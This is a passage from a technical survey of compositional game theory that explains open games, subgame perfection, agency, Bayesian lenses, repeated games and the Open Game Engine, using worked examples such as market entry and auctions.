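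Suppose a trader can reach a market by a free road or by a road with a toll of 1. The trader's decision is G, the journey is H, and k is the price the goods fetch at the market. If the price is p, the trader gets p by the free road and p − 1 by the toll road. T_εG accepts the toll road at ε = 1/2, because changing each payoff by 1/2 can make them equal. In the whole game we can change only the price, which changes both payoffs equally. The toll road is always worse by 1, so T_ε(H ∘ G) rejects it however large ε is.

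Closing a game makes the problem more severe. Once the prisoner's dilemma includes its payoff table, no payoffs enter from outside, so T_ε has none to change. The approximated closed game has (D,D) as its only equilibrium for every ε. If we approximate the two prisoners at ε = 1/2 and then attach the table, (C,C) is also an equilibrium. A modeller who wants approximate equilibria therefore has to approximate the components before closing the game.

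### Replacing a component by a similar one

Ghani uses T_ε to define a distance between selection functions. The distance d(s, s′) is the greatest lower bound of all ε for which T_ε s′ accepts everything that s accepts and T_ε s accepts everything that s′ accepts. For example, a firm that ignores gains of up to £10 is at distance 5 from a maximiser. A player who always defects is infinitely far from a maximiser, although the two behave identically in the prisoner's dilemma. This is because, for any ε, some payoffs favour cooperation by more than 2ε, so no permitted change makes defection optimal.

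Classical results usually compare payoff tables instead of players. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) considers distances between games with a fixed number of players and strategies. According to *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019), if the payoffs in two tables differ by at most ε everywhere, every exact equilibrium of one is a 2ε-equilibrium of the other. Someone who estimates payoffs from simulations can therefore bound how much a player could gain in the true game by deviating from an equilibrium of the estimated one. Ghani's distance compares players, and it covers every payoff function at once.

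When players move simultaneously, replacing each part with a close approximation gives a close approximation of the whole. If s is within ε of s′ and t is within ε of t′, then s ⊗ t is within ε of s′ ⊗ t′. The errors do not accumulate, so a hundred firms that each ignore gains of up to £10 are still within distance 5 of a hundred maximisers. This inference from the parts to the whole fails for sequential games.

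Ghani states without proof that replacing parts of a sequential game can increase the distance, but only in a bounded way. The bound fails if we carry the same distance over unchanged to open games. For example, we can replace the two maximising prisoners with a pair who ignore gains of up to 1. The two pairs are 1/2 apart, but once we attach the payoff table, the maximisers' game has one equilibrium and the other has four. Since T_ε changes nothing in a closed game, the distance between these two games is infinite.

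A weaker guarantee holds. If we replace G′ and H′ with games that have the same strategies and lenses and are within ε of them, every equilibrium of the new compound is an equilibrium of T_εH′ ∘ T_εG′. For maximisers, this means no player could gain more than 2ε by deviating alone.

That limits the size of each player's mistake but not its effect on the other players. Suppose a publisher can offer a free newsletter, which earns it 1, or require readers to share their data. If a reader agrees to share, the publisher earns 100 and the reader loses 0.1. If the reader refuses, both get 0. A maximising reader refuses, so the publisher offers the free newsletter. If we replace this reader with one who ignores gains of up to 0.1, and whose distance from the maximising reader is only 0.05, there is a new equilibrium. The publisher requires the data, and the reader agrees because refusing would gain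 them only 0.1. The publisher then earns 100 instead of 1.

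## Subgame perfection, game trees and named players

In the market entry game, an incumbent can plan to fight in order to keep the entrant out, even though fighting after entry would give it −1 instead of 1. This plan counts as part of an equilibrium in open games, and several later versions of the theory were meant to exclude it.

### Four equilibria and an empty threat

Each of the incumbent's strategies assigns a move to In and a dummy move to Out, so the incumbent has four strategies and the game has eight pure strategy profiles.

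| Entrant | Incumbent after In | Incumbent after Out | Payoffs | Who would deviate | Nash equilibrium | Subgame perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In | Accommodate | Accommodate | 1, 1 | nobody | yes | yes |
| In | Accommodate | Fight | 1, 1 | nobody | yes | yes |
| In | Fight | Accommodate | −1, −1 | both | no | no |
| In | Fight | Fight | −1, −1 | both | no | no |
| Out | Accommodate | Accommodate | 0, 2 | entrant | no | no |
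| Out | Accommodate | Fight | 0, 2 | entrant | no | no |
| Out | Fight | Accommodate | 0, 2 | nobody | yes | no |
| Out | Fight | Fight | 0, 2 | nobody | yes | no |

Four profiles are Nash equilibria. In the last two, the entrant stays out because the incumbent plans to fight. Game theorists call this an empty threat, because the incumbent would do better to accommodate if the entrant came in. The game is a standard exercise, and *Subgame Perfection* uses the same payoffs in a problem where students must find a Nash equilibrium of this kind.

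A subgame is the part of a game tree that follows some branching point, provided that no information set links it to branching points outside. A subgame perfect equilibrium is a profile that is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including subgames that play never reaches. In the subgame after In, only the incumbent moves, and its only equilibrium is to accommodate. This excludes the last two rows of the table. The first two rows remain because they differ only in the dummy move.

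Open games keep the threat because of the context that sequential composition gives the incumbent. If the entrant stays out, the incumbent's past is Out and both its moves give it a payoff of 2, so every strategy is a best response. The entrant's future, however, includes the incumbent's reply to In. The composition rule therefore uses the incumbent's whole strategy to find the entrant's best move, but checks that strategy only against the move the entrant actually makes.

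### What sequential composition adds

In May 2021, Robin Piedeleu asked in the online discussion *subgame perfect equilibrium for open games* what sequential composition is for if it yields only Nash equilibria. Piedeleu argued that the first player acts as if nobody will observe their move, so the second player might as well move at the same time. Hedges replied that because the second game has an input X, its player's strategy can be a function on X. He wrote that a strategy "can only be contingent on things in your causal past", which excludes simultaneous moves.

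Matching pennies supports Hedges. The game has no pure equilibrium when the players reveal their coins together. If the player who wants the coins to differ instead moves second and sees the first coin, that player can always win with the plan "show the opposite". The first player then compares the two faces against this plan rather than against a fixed coin, which one face would beat. Both faces lose to the plan, so both are optimal, and the game has two pure equilibria.

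Piedeleu was right on the narrower point that the first player's context holds the second player's plan fixed, and that nothing makes the first player consider whether the second would carry it out. *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, a textbook chapter, describes the same assumption in classical games that omit the order of moves. Each player chooses a plan once and cannot change it as events unfold.

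We can make this assumption literal in the entry game. Suppose the incumbent programs a machine to carry out one of its four plans while the entrant chooses between In and Out, and neither firm observes the other's choice. This simultaneous game has the same eight profiles, payoffs and best responses as the original, but the threat to fight is now credible because the incumbent cannot stop the machine. Sequential composition determines which strategies are available, but the resulting equilibria are those of players who commit to their plans in advance.

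### Requiring optimality at every state

Requiring a good move after every observation, including those that do not occur, does not solve the problem if we impose it on the incumbent's decision alone. When the entrant stays out, the payoff box has already received a copy of Out, so the decision's future gives 2 for both moves. The new condition tests every part of the strategy against that same future, so fighting after In still passes, even though it would give the incumbent a lower payoff than the other move.

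The repair works if the component under test also contains the wire that copies the observation and outputs the observation together with the new move. Its future then gives a payoff for every pair of moves, so we can require

σ(x) ∈ argmax k(x, –) for every x in X,

where k is now the incumbent's payoff from each pair. At x = In, the condition forces the incumbent to accommodate. The entrant's future is then In ↦ 1 and Out ↦ 0, so the only remaining equilibria are the two in which the entrant comes in.

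Ghani, Kupke and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Game Theory with Mixed Strategies*, use this condition in another entry game, and they also allow randomised strategies. Two firms decide in turn whether to enter a new market. If both enter, each loses 10. A firm that enters alone gets 5, and a firm that stays out gets 0. Under the ordinary composition rule, this game has three pure equilibria:

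- The first firm enters, and the second does the opposite of the first.
- The first firm enters, and the second always stays out.
- The first firm stays out, and the second always enters.

The second firm should enter if the first firm stays out, which rules out the second profile. It should stay out if the first firm enters, which rules out the third profile. Only the first profile is subgame perfect, and Ghani, Kupke and colleagues find no other equilibrium, even with randomised strategies.

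In a longer game, a modeller has to impose the condition at every stage. If the modeller imposes it only once, on everything after the first move, the later players will be in equilibrium after each first move, but an empty threat at the third stage can still influence the choice at the second. The condition also becomes part of the component, so a modeller who wants the ordinary Nash equilibria needs a different version of the game.

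Hedges had earlier tried to change the composition rule itself, defining a second version of ∘ for subgame perfection in his thesis. This version and ⊗ do not form a symmetric monoidal category, so string diagrams are no longer reliable. By the 2021 discussion he considered the problem more or less solved, but called it "kind of embarrassing how difficult this turns out to be".

### Finding equilibria with maps between games

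In *Morphisms of open games*, Hedges leaves the games and the composition rules unchanged, then distinguishes between the games' equilibria using maps between open games that preserve best responses. These maps are the arrows of his double category.

The useful maps start from the trivial game, which has no inputs or outputs and one profile that is a best response to itself. A map from this game to G amounts to a profile σ and a continuation k such that

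(σ, σ) ∈ B_G(h, k) for every history h.

The profile therefore has to be an equilibrium whatever happened before G began. Hedges calls the pair (σ, k) a state of G, but we can call it an equilibrium state to avoid confusion with the state x that records the past.

Equilibrium states compose in sequence. If τ is an equilibrium state of H for k, and σ is an equilibrium state of G for k ∘ τ, then (σ, τ) is an equilibrium state of H ∘ G for k. We first find a strategy for the later game that works after every history, then let the players in the earlier game respond to it. Hedges calls this result "backward induction", and it applies to whole components as well as single moves.

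The converse fails in the entry game. The complete game has only one history, since nothing comes before it, so its equilibrium states are the four Nash equilibria. The incumbent's part has two possible histories, In and Out, and in each of its equilibrium states the incumbent accommodates after In. So only the equilibria in the first two rows of the table can be assembled from equilibrium states of the parts. Hedges proves more generally that in games where n players each move once and see all earlier moves, the equilibrium states are the Nash equilibria, and those that can be assembled stage by stage are the subgame perfect equilibria.

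This approach lets a modeller look for either kind of equilibrium in the same open game, as in classical theory, but the modeller has to remember how the game was assembled. The entry game and the version with the machine have the same best response relation once they are closed. In the machine version, neither firm observes anything and the only subgame is the whole game, so all four equilibria are subgame perfect. A procedure that receives only the closed game therefore cannot correctly identify the subgame perfect equilibria of both versions.

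With simultaneous moves, equilibrium states of G₁ and G₂ combine into an equilibrium state of G₁ ⊗ G₂ when each game's payoff depends only on its own moves. This rule covers only the trivial case where the players do not interact. If two firms compete simultaneously for a market, one has to find their equilibrium directly. That equilibrium can then serve as a single component in backward induction.

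### Different games after different moves

The dummy move in the entry game is there only because the type of H requires the incumbent to move after Out as well as In. Hedges uses the term "dependent subgames" for games in which an early choice leads to completely different continuations. He models them with products. Suppose we have two games

G₁: (X₁, S) → (Y₁, R)

G₂: (X₂, S) → (Y₂, R).

The product of the two games has type (X₁ + X₂, S) → (Y₁ + Y₂, R). The plus sign means a union in which each element keeps a label showing which set it came from. The label on the incoming state determines which game the players play. They need a profile for each game, but the best response relation tests only the profile for the game they play.

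In Hedges's version of the entry game, both firms choose simultaneously whether to fight after entry, and the continuation after Out has no players. The continuations after Out and In each have exactly one equilibrium state. An equilibrium state of their product consists of one for each continuation, so the product also has exactly one. It returns 0 to the entrant after Out and 3 after In, so the entrant comes in and both firms accommodate. The complete game has two more Nash equilibria. In both, the incumbent plans to fight and the entrant stays out. They differ only in what the entrant plans to do after In.

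The entrant makes two decisions in this game, one before and one after entry. The definition of an open game does not record that the same firm makes both.

### Decisions without players

For example, suppose an entrant facing a price war can either quit the market or stay until the incumbent gives in.

| Moves | Entrant's payoff | Incumbent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 0 | 2 |
| In, Accommodate | 1 | 1 |
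| In, Fight, Quit | −1 | 2 |
| In, Fight, Stay | 2 | −1 |

As an open game, this is a sequence of three decisions. Consider the profile (Out, Fight, Quit), which lists the entrant's first move, the incumbent's reply to entry and the entrant's response to a price war. Given the other two strategies, entering would earn the entrant −1, so Out is optimal. Play never reaches the other two decisions, so they automatically satisfy the equilibrium condition. The profile is therefore an equilibrium of the open game.

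This strategy profile is not a Nash equilibrium of the classical game, because the entrant controls both its decisions and can change them together to In and Stay, which earns it 2 against an incumbent who fights. The open game leaves out this deviation because it treats the two decisions as belonging to separate players. This is why the theorem on sequential games by Ghani, Hedges and their co-authors required a different player at each stage.

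In this example, subgame perfection would also exclude the profile, because Quit is a bad choice after a price war. Subgame perfection does not help when moves are hidden. Suppose a company has two offices, and each must choose between old and new software without seeing the other's choice. The company earns 1 if both choose the old software, 2 if both choose the new, and 0 if they differ. Choosing the old software in both offices is an equilibrium if the offices are separate players, but not if the company makes both decisions. The only subgame is the whole game, so subgame perfection excludes no equilibria.

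### Open games with agency

Capucci, Ghani and colleagues add players by separating the structure of a game from the preferences of those who play it. They call the structure an arena, and it is a parametrised lens. An ordinary lens has a left and a right boundary. A parametrised lens has a third, drawn at the top, through which players insert their strategies and receive their rewards. If Σ is the set of strategy profiles and W the set of reward vectors, the arena consists of two functions

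play: Σ × X → Y

coplay: Σ × X × R → W × S.

Coplay now returns two values. One is the rewards, which go up to the players, and the other is the coutility, which goes left to whatever came earlier. An open game with agency consists of an arena and a selection function

ε: (Σ → W) → P(Σ).

To find the equilibria in a context (x, k), we insert each profile σ into the arena in turn. The arena produces a move from σ and x, the function k converts that move into a utility, and coplay converts the utility into rewards. This gives a function from Σ to W, and ε returns the profiles that count as good for that function.

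If there are several players, Σ and W are products, with one strategy set and one reward set per player. Each player has a selection function of their own, and ε is the Nash product of these functions. In the game with a price war, the incumbent's strategy set is {Accommodate, Fight}, while the entrant's strategy is a pair of moves. At (Out, Fight, Quit) the entrant now compares four pairs:

(Out, Quit) ↦ 0

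(Out, Stay) ↦ 0

(In, Quit) ↦ −1

(In, Stay) ↦ 2.

Argmax returns only (In, Stay), so the profile is no longer an equilibrium. Checking all eight profiles in the same way leaves one equilibrium, in which the entrant comes in and would stay through a price war, so the incumbent accommodates.

Regrouping changes who owns a decision. It rearranges the wires at the top of the arena without altering what happens inside it. This is a case of reparametrisation, which means attaching a lens to the top boundary. Other lenses can add up the rewards from several rounds before a player sees them, or copy one move into two places so that a player must make the same choice in both.

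Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues also use the copying lens outside game theory, to describe a generative adversarial network. In this machine learning system, one neural network produces images and another, the discriminator, scores how realistic they look. The discriminator appears twice in the diagram, once for generated images and once for real ones. Copying a single set of parameters into both places makes the two discriminators one player, and the backward pass adds up their gradients.

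Changing the arena in these ways does not determine the new selection functions. Knowing that two players each maximise their own reward does not determine what a single player in charge of both decisions would want. Capucci, Ghani and colleagues therefore recommend building the whole arena before attaching the selection functions. This gives up part of the original theory's appeal, because a component with its players already attached may need new selection functions if those players also make decisions elsewhere.

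Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues show that every open game with agency determines an ordinary open game, but not the other way round. The conversion calculates the equilibria for every context and discards the rewards. The resulting game no longer shows whether two decisions belonged to one player or two.

### Choosing which arena to play

Capucci, Ghani and colleagues define two ways of combining arenas A₁ and A₂ when only one of them will be played. One is external choice, written A₁ & A₂, in which the environment chooses the arena. The players do not know which arena they will face, so they need a strategy for each, but they receive rewards only from the one they play. External choice does for arenas what Hedges's product does for open games.

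In an internal choice, written A₁ ⊕ A₂, the environment supplies a starting state for each arena, and the players choose which arena to play. Their joint strategy consists of that choice and a profile for the chosen arena alone.

| | External choice | Internal choice |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the arena | the environment | the players |
| Starting states | one, for the chosen arena | one for each arena |
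| Strategy profiles | one for each arena | one, for the chosen arena |
| Rewards | from the chosen arena | from the chosen arena |

Internal choice does not specify which player decides, so the modeller has to add a rule. In one example, every player votes for an arena and submits a strategy for every arena. If one arena wins a majority, the players play it with the strategies they submitted for it. Otherwise they go to a default arena, which might just penalise everyone.

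Both operators require the arenas to share the same set R of utilities on the right, although their states, moves and coutilities can differ. Capucci, Ghani and colleagues attribute this restriction to lenses themselves and defer removing it to a theory in which the type of a utility can depend on earlier moves.

### Translating a game tree

With these operators, Capucci, Ghani and colleagues translate any finite game tree into an open game with agency. The translation works up from the endpoints, each of which becomes an arena with no decisions. A branching point becomes a decision by its player, followed by an external choice between the arenas for its branches. If that player already has decisions further down the tree, regrouping combines the new decision with those.

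The game with a price war takes three steps:

1. The lowest branching point becomes the entrant's decision between Quit and Stay.
2. The incumbent's branching point becomes a decision between Accommodate and Fight. After Accommodate the game stops, and after Fight it continues with the arena from step 1.
3. The root becomes the entrant's decision between Out and In. After Out the game stops, and after In it continues with the arena from step 2. Regrouping then gives both of the entrant's decisions to one player.

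The finished arena outputs one of the four paths through the tree. The modeller attaches the payoff table as the arena's continuation and gives each player an argmax selection function. Capucci, Ghani and colleagues prove that the equilibria of the resulting game are exactly the Nash equilibria of the tree. Because external choice allows different continuations after different moves, the tree can be lopsided and needs no dummy moves.

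For a tree with imperfect information, the translation first ignores the information sets and then restores them with the copying lens. In matching pennies as a tree, the first player chooses heads or tails, and the second has a branching point after each. Without the information set, the second player chooses a face separately at each point. The second player therefore has four strategies, and the game has eight profiles and two equilibria, in which the second player shows the opposite face to the first.

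The copying lens replaces the second player's two choices with one, and copies the chosen face to both branching points. The second player now has two strategies, neither of which depends on the first player's coin. The game has four profiles and no pure equilibrium, as expected when the coins are revealed together. The lens restricts the strategies that the player can insert but leaves the underlying arena unchanged. The theorem on Nash equilibria also covers these games.

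Neither translation theorem concerns subgame perfect equilibria. If we translate the original entry game without the dummy move, four profiles remain, and two are equilibria. In one, the entrant comes in and the incumbent accommodates. In the other, the entrant stays out because the incumbent would fight. Naming the players prevents the entrant's two decisions from being treated as if rival players made them, but it doesn't rule out the second equilibrium, where play never reaches the incumbent's only decision.

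### Moving the players' reasoning into the backward pass

Capucci (2023), in *Diegetic Representation of Feedback in Open Games*, later criticised this approach, including his own contribution to it. In an open game with agency, the arena sends payoffs backward, but strategies are compared outside it. Someone has to close the arena, calculate the whole function from profiles to rewards and pass it to the selection function. Capucci concludes that open games with agency have no agents, because the players' reasoning is not part of the system. "Diegetic" is a term from the study of narrative for whatever exists inside a story's world.

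His alternative sends entire payoff functions backward instead of single payoffs. Let P be the set of payoff vectors, with one number per player. A component with play function play: Σ × X → Y receives a function u: Y → P from the right. For the current profile σ and state x, it computes two new functions:

u_Σ(σ′) = u(play(σ′, x))

u_X(x′) = u(play(σ, x′)).

The function u_Σ goes up to the players and gives the payoffs of every other strategy they could have used in the current state. The function u_X goes left and gives the payoffs of every other state they could have received, with their strategy held fixed. The modeller no longer has to specify coplay separately, because the play function determines it.

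In one profile of the entry game, the entrant stays out and the incumbent always plans to fight. The backward pass starts with the full payoff table. The incumbent's state is Out, so it receives a function that assigns a payoff of 2 to each of its four strategies. The entrant receives a function that sends In to −1 and Out to 0. Each firm applies argmax to its own payoffs, so the incumbent returns all four strategies and the entrant returns Out.

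The closed game is therefore a process that takes a profile and returns the set of best responses to it. For games in normal form, Capucci proves that a profile is a Nash equilibrium exactly when it is a best response to itself. The entry profile above meets this condition, so this version still accepts the empty threat. The incumbent never receives the payoffs for fighting after In, because its payoff function holds fixed the entrant's choice to stay out.

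Non-cooperative behaviour comes from a single step, which Capucci calls the Nashator. Given a payoff function u on pairs of moves and the current pair (x, y), it gives u(–, y) to one player and u(x, –) to the other. In the prisoner's dilemma at (D,D), the full payoff function includes the entry for (C,C), where both players would be better off. After this step, each player sees only the payoffs from changing their own move, so neither sees the entry for (C,C). Without the Nashator, both players receive the full function and can consider joint deviations, as a coalition would.

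A coalition can always be split in this way, but Capucci notes that there is no standard way to form one, since its members must first agree how to share their payoffs. If one player moves first and third, converting each stage separately turns that player into two players, so the modeller has to combine the three stages into one play function before adding the backward pass.

The construction closely resembles backpropagation, the method for training neural networks by passing derivatives backward through their layers. Payoff functions take the place of derivatives, and a selection function takes the place of the rule that turns a derivative into a change of parameters. According to Capucci, the main difference is the Nashator, which discards the payoffs of joint deviations when it splits a payoff function. Splitting the derivative of a loss with respect to two parameters loses nothing,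 because that derivative is the pair of separate derivatives.

The analogy suggests running a game as a learning process, by choosing one strategy from each returned set and starting again. This process may not reach an equilibrium. In matching pennies, if both coins start on heads and both players switch to their best responses simultaneously at each step, play moves from (heads, heads) to (heads, tails), then (tails, tails), then (tails, heads), and returns to (heads, heads) on the fourth step.

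Capucci presents the work as unfinished. He covers only deterministic games with complete information and uses the same set P of payoff vectors for every component. He concedes that sharing P "defeats the point of compositionality", because a game with an extra player needs longer vectors. Adding one firm to a market, for example, would change the type of every existing component. Sharing P also sends each player's payoffs to all the others. He expects that giving each component its own payoffs would solve both problems, but he uses the shared set because it is easier to explain.

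## Chance, private information, repetition and the software

The original open games are deterministic and end after a fixed number of moves, and every player knows all the payoffs. Many economic models break at least one of these conditions. For example, bidders in an auction do not know what the item is worth to their rivals, and firms face uncertain demand. Later versions of the theory add chance, private information and endless repetition. The Open Game Engine software makes some of these models practical to analyse.

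### Why random lenses do not compose

The first working definition of open games with chance took about six months, although Bolt (2019), in *Probability and nondeterminism in compositional game theory*, recalls expecting that a slight change would be enough. The obvious change of this kind is to make both functions of a lens random. The forward function then becomes X → D(Y) and the backward function becomes X × R → D(S), where D(Y) is the set of probability distributions on Y with finitely many possible outcomes.

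The difficulty comes from the rule for composing lenses,

u(x, q) = u₁(x, u₂(v₁(x), q)).

The backward pass calculates v₁(x) a second time. The result is the same as before if v₁ is an ordinary function, but if v₁ is random, the backward pass draws a new sample, which may differ from the first.

For example, suppose a coin toss sends its result to a judge, who passes it on to a witness. The witness reports back the face it saw, and the judge pays 1 if the report matches the toss, so the payment should always be 1. If we join the judge to the witness first, the pair receives one face, compares it with itself and pays 1. The payment is still 1 after we add the coin on the left. But if we join the coin to the judge first, their combined backward function has no record of the toss, so it tosses again. The witness's report matches this new toss half the time, so the expected payment is 1/2.

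The result now depends on which games we join first, so a string diagram no longer describes a single game. Bolt traces the failure to copying. Tossing a coin and copying the result always gives two matching faces, but tossing two coins may not. Only deterministic processes give the same result whether we copy the output or run the process twice.

### Lenses with a memory

Bolt, Hedges and Zahn, in *Bayesian open games*, solve the problem with a more general kind of lens that the mathematician Mitchell Riley had already studied. It has several names, including optic and coend lens. A coend lens from (X,S) to (Y,R) consists of a set A and two random functions

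X → D(A × Y)

A × R → D(S).

The forward function draws a and y together, sends y onwards and keeps a. The backward function uses the stored a, so it doesn't repeat the draw. In the example, the coin and the judge store the toss in A, and the payment is 1 however we place the brackets. An ordinary lens is the special case in which the memory is the input x. When two of these lenses are composed, the memory of the composite is the pair (a, b) of their memories.

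The same lens behaviour can have several descriptions. A lens might store "heads" and convert it to the number 1 on the way back, or convert it first and store the 1. The coend, a construction from category theory, treats two descriptions as equal if we can turn one into the other by moving such a step from one side of the memory to the other. So the contents of the memory matter only through their effect on the lens's outputs.

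Contexts need a similar repair. In a deterministic game, a pair of observations (x₁, x₂) splits into x₁ for one player and x₂ for the other without losing anything. A random pair also has a correlation, which disappears if we record only the distribution of each half. Bolt and his co-authors found that side-by-side composition breaks down if a context keeps the past and the future separate. Their contexts have three parts:

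- a set Θ of facts that the player cannot observe
- a joint distribution p on Θ × X
- a function k: Θ × Y → D(R).

The past and the future now share Θ. After observing x, a player updates their beliefs about θ by Bayes' rule,

p(θ | x) = p(θ, x) / Σ p(θ′, x),

where the sum runs over every θ′ in Θ. The player then chooses the move y with the highest expected value of k(θ, y). A strategy is a best response if it does this for every x that has positive probability.

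Bolt and colleagues illustrate this with two coins that are biased in the same direction. Each lands on its favoured side 75 per cent of the time, but the player does not know which side that is. The player sees one coin and guesses the other, winning 1 for a correct guess. Two heads and two tails each have probability 5/16, and each of the two mixed results has probability 3/16. After seeing heads, the player therefore expects heads on the hidden coin with probability 5/8 and should guess heads. If the context recorded each coin's distribution separately, the coins would look fair and independent, and every guess would have an expected payoff of 1/2.

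### An auction with private values

John Harsanyi introduced the standard treatment of private information in game theory. He represented what a player knows privately as that player's "type" and had a chance move draw all the types at the start. Every player knows the joint distribution of types but sees only their own type. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile in which every type of every player maximises expected payoff, given the others' strategies.

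Bolt and colleagues apply this to a first-price sealed-bid auction with two bidders. The higher bidder wins and pays their own bid, and a coin toss settles ties. In the string diagram, a chance box on the left draws both bidders' values. Each value splits into two copies, one for its bidder and one for the payoff box. The two bidders sit side by side, and their bids also go to the payoff box, which returns a payoff to each.

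They give no numbers, so suppose the item is worth either £1 or £4 to each bidder, with equal probability, and bids are whole pounds. Consider the profile in which each bidder bids £0 if their value is £1 and £1 if it is £4. For a bidder whose value is £4, the hidden fact θ is the rival's value, and k gives the expected payoff of each bid with the rival's plan held fixed. The table gives this bidder's expected payoff when the two values are independent and when they are equal with probability 3/4.

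| Bid | Independent values | Correlated values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 1.875 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With independent values, a high-value bidder who bids £1 either beats a low-value rival and gains £3, or ties with a high-value rival and gains £1.50 on average. The two cases are equally likely, so the expected gain is £2.25, more than from any other bid. A bidder whose value is £1 can gain only by bidding £0 and winning a tie. The profile is therefore an equilibrium.

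When the values are correlated, a bidder who values the item at £4 expects the rival to value it at £4 with probability 3/4. This makes a tie more likely, so raising the bid to 2 increases the bidder's expected payoff by 0.125. The original profile is no longer an equilibrium, but it becomes one if both bidders instead bid 2 when their value is £4. Each bidder's value is still £1 or £4 with equal probability, so a context that recorded each bidder's distribution separately would be the same for both auctions.

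Bolt and colleagues prove that this construction works for every game in Harsanyi's form and gives the same best responses as the classical game. Mixed Nash equilibria and correlated equilibria are special cases. In a correlated equilibrium, a chance device privately recommends a move to each player, and no player gains by ignoring the recommendation.

Sequential moves can also carry information. In the market for lemons, a model based on work by the economist George Akerlof, the seller of a used car knows its quality and names a price, and the buyer sees only the price. In the diagram, a copy of the quality goes to the payoff box but not to the buyer. The buyer must infer the quality from the price, knowing that the seller would not sell a good car cheaply but might ask a high price for a bad one. As a result, good cars may go unsold even when both sides would gain from a sale.

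The equilibrium can still depend on an implausible response to a price that nobody asks, as it can with empty threats. Classical refinements such as perfect Bayesian equilibrium specify what players believe after unexpected moves, but Bolt and colleagues leave open whether these can be made compositional. Their translation of game trees also works only for balanced trees, in which every path has the same length and every branching point on a level belongs to the same player. Other trees need dummy moves, which they call unsatisfactory.

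### Randomising only the strategies

Ghani, Kupke and colleagues add mixed strategies with less machinery. They leave the play and coplay functions deterministic and change only the equilibrium function, which now specifies which probability distributions over strategy profiles are equilibria. It must be possible to average payoffs, so that players can compare expected values. In simultaneous games, each player maximises expected payoff while the other randomises independently, and matching pennies has its usual mixed equilibrium.

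Sequential games are harder because, when the first player randomises, the second game receives a distribution over moves, but its equilibrium function takes a single move. Ghani, Kupke and colleagues handle this with a distributive law, a rule that converts a distribution over sets into a set of distributions. For each move the first player might make, the rule takes a strategy that is good after that move, then mixes these strategies in proportion to the probabilities of the moves.

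This rule can accept strategies that are far from optimal. Suppose the first player is indifferent between showing heads and tails, and shows heads with probability 1/3. The second player sees the coin and wants to name its face. "Always say heads" is a good strategy if the coin shows heads, and "always say tails" is good if it shows tails. The rule therefore accepts a second player who picks "always heads" with probability 1/3 and "always tails" with probability 2/3, whatever the coin shows. This player is right with probability 1/9 + 4/9 = 5/9, but could always be right by naming the face they see.

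The problem disappears if the second player's strategy must be optimal after every observation, as in the paper's subgame perfect rule for its market entry game. Ghani, Kupke and colleagues write that they do not know what their rule does in general without that condition. Their method also has no chance moves or private types, and they leave correlated equilibria for later work. The method is simpler than Bolt's approach when only the players randomise, but it could not directly represent the auction above.

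### Games that never end

*A Compositional Treatment of Iterated Open Games* constructs an infinitely repeated game from a single round G. The infinite game, written G_ω, has to satisfy

G_ω ≅ (Y → G_ω) ∘ G.

In words, playing forever means playing one round and then playing forever, with a separate plan for each possible result Y of that round. The symbol ≅ means the two sides have the same structure.

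This equation resembles the way programmers define an infinite list, by specifying how to split it into a first item and another infinite list. A game that splits into one round and a remainder is called a coalgebra. G_ω is the final coalgebra, which means that every other coalgebra of the same kind maps into it in exactly one way.

The outcome of G_ω is an infinite sequence of moves. A strategy assigns a one-round strategy to every finite history, and the function k assigns a utility to each infinite sequence. Economists usually fix a method for combining payoffs from all rounds, such as discounting later payoffs. Here k can be any function, so a modeller can choose the method later.

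A profile is an equilibrium if, after every finite history, its strategy for the next round is an equilibrium of G, given that all later rounds follow the profile. The paper expresses this as a greatest fixed point, the largest collection of profiles that meet this condition in the first round and whose continuations also belong to the collection.

The paper uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma as motivation but does not solve it. We can solve it for the payoffs used earlier if each round counts three quarters as much as the one before. Suppose both players cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever. Mutual cooperation is worth 2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + …, or 8, to each player. If someone defects now, the mutual defection in later rounds is worth 3 to each player. So as long as nobody has defected, the players face the payoffs in this table.

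| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays C | 8, 8 | 3, 6 |
| Row plays D | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

This is a stag hunt, and (C,C) is one of its equilibria. After a defection, the future is worth 3 whatever the players do, so adding it to the original payoffs leaves D dominant. The plan passes the test after every history, so cooperation is an equilibrium. The same calculation works whenever each round counts at least half as much as the one before.

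Defecting in every round is also an equilibrium of the repeated game. The construction therefore shows how players can cooperate even though (D,D) is the only equilibrium of a single round, but it does not predict that they will.

The test also checks changes to only one round at a time, which is not enough for every k. Suppose a single player gets 1 for choosing D in every round and 0 for any other sequence. The plan "always C" passes because changing one round still gives 0, yet switching to D forever would give 1. The entrant with two decisions has the same problem, but here the game has infinitely many rounds. A standard result rules out such cases when payoffs are discounted and come from a finite table, because distant rounds then hardly matter. The paper leaves the exact link to subgame perfect equilibrium for future work.

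Two further restrictions keep the mathematics manageable. Each round must pass utility back unchanged, because otherwise the equation for the infinite game's coutility may not have a unique solution. The rounds also have no state, so the model cannot represent a fishery whose stock depends on earlier catches.

### Checking equilibria by computer

Working through the contexts of a Bayesian open game by hand quickly becomes impractical. The Open Game Engine is a library for the programming language Haskell that does these calculations. Modellers describe a game in a small language that corresponds roughly to string diagrams. Inside the program, the CyberCat Institute explains, an open game consists of two functions:

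- "play" takes a strategy profile and returns a lens
- "evaluate" takes a strategy profile and a context, and returns a report on the profile.

In the theory, the report is "yes" if the profile is an equilibrium and "no" otherwise. The engine returns a longer record for each decision, with the player's move and its payoff, the best available move and its payoff, and what the player could and could not observe. For the auction with correlated values, a record for a bidder with a value of £4 would show a bid of 1 with a payoff of 1.875 and a better bid of 2 with a payoff of 2. A modeller can also rerun the evaluation with different parameters, for example to find how strong the correlation has to be before the lower bid stops being optimal.

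The engine checks whether a strategy profile is an equilibrium but does not find equilibria, so the user has to propose a profile. In the small auction, with bids from 0 to 4, each bidder has 25 pure strategies, and a computer could check all 625 profiles. With ten possible values and ten possible bids, each bidder has ten billion strategies, which makes too many profiles to check them all.

Each record covers a single decision, so if a player moves more than once, the modeller has to check separately whether that player could gain by changing several decisions together.

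### From checking to learning

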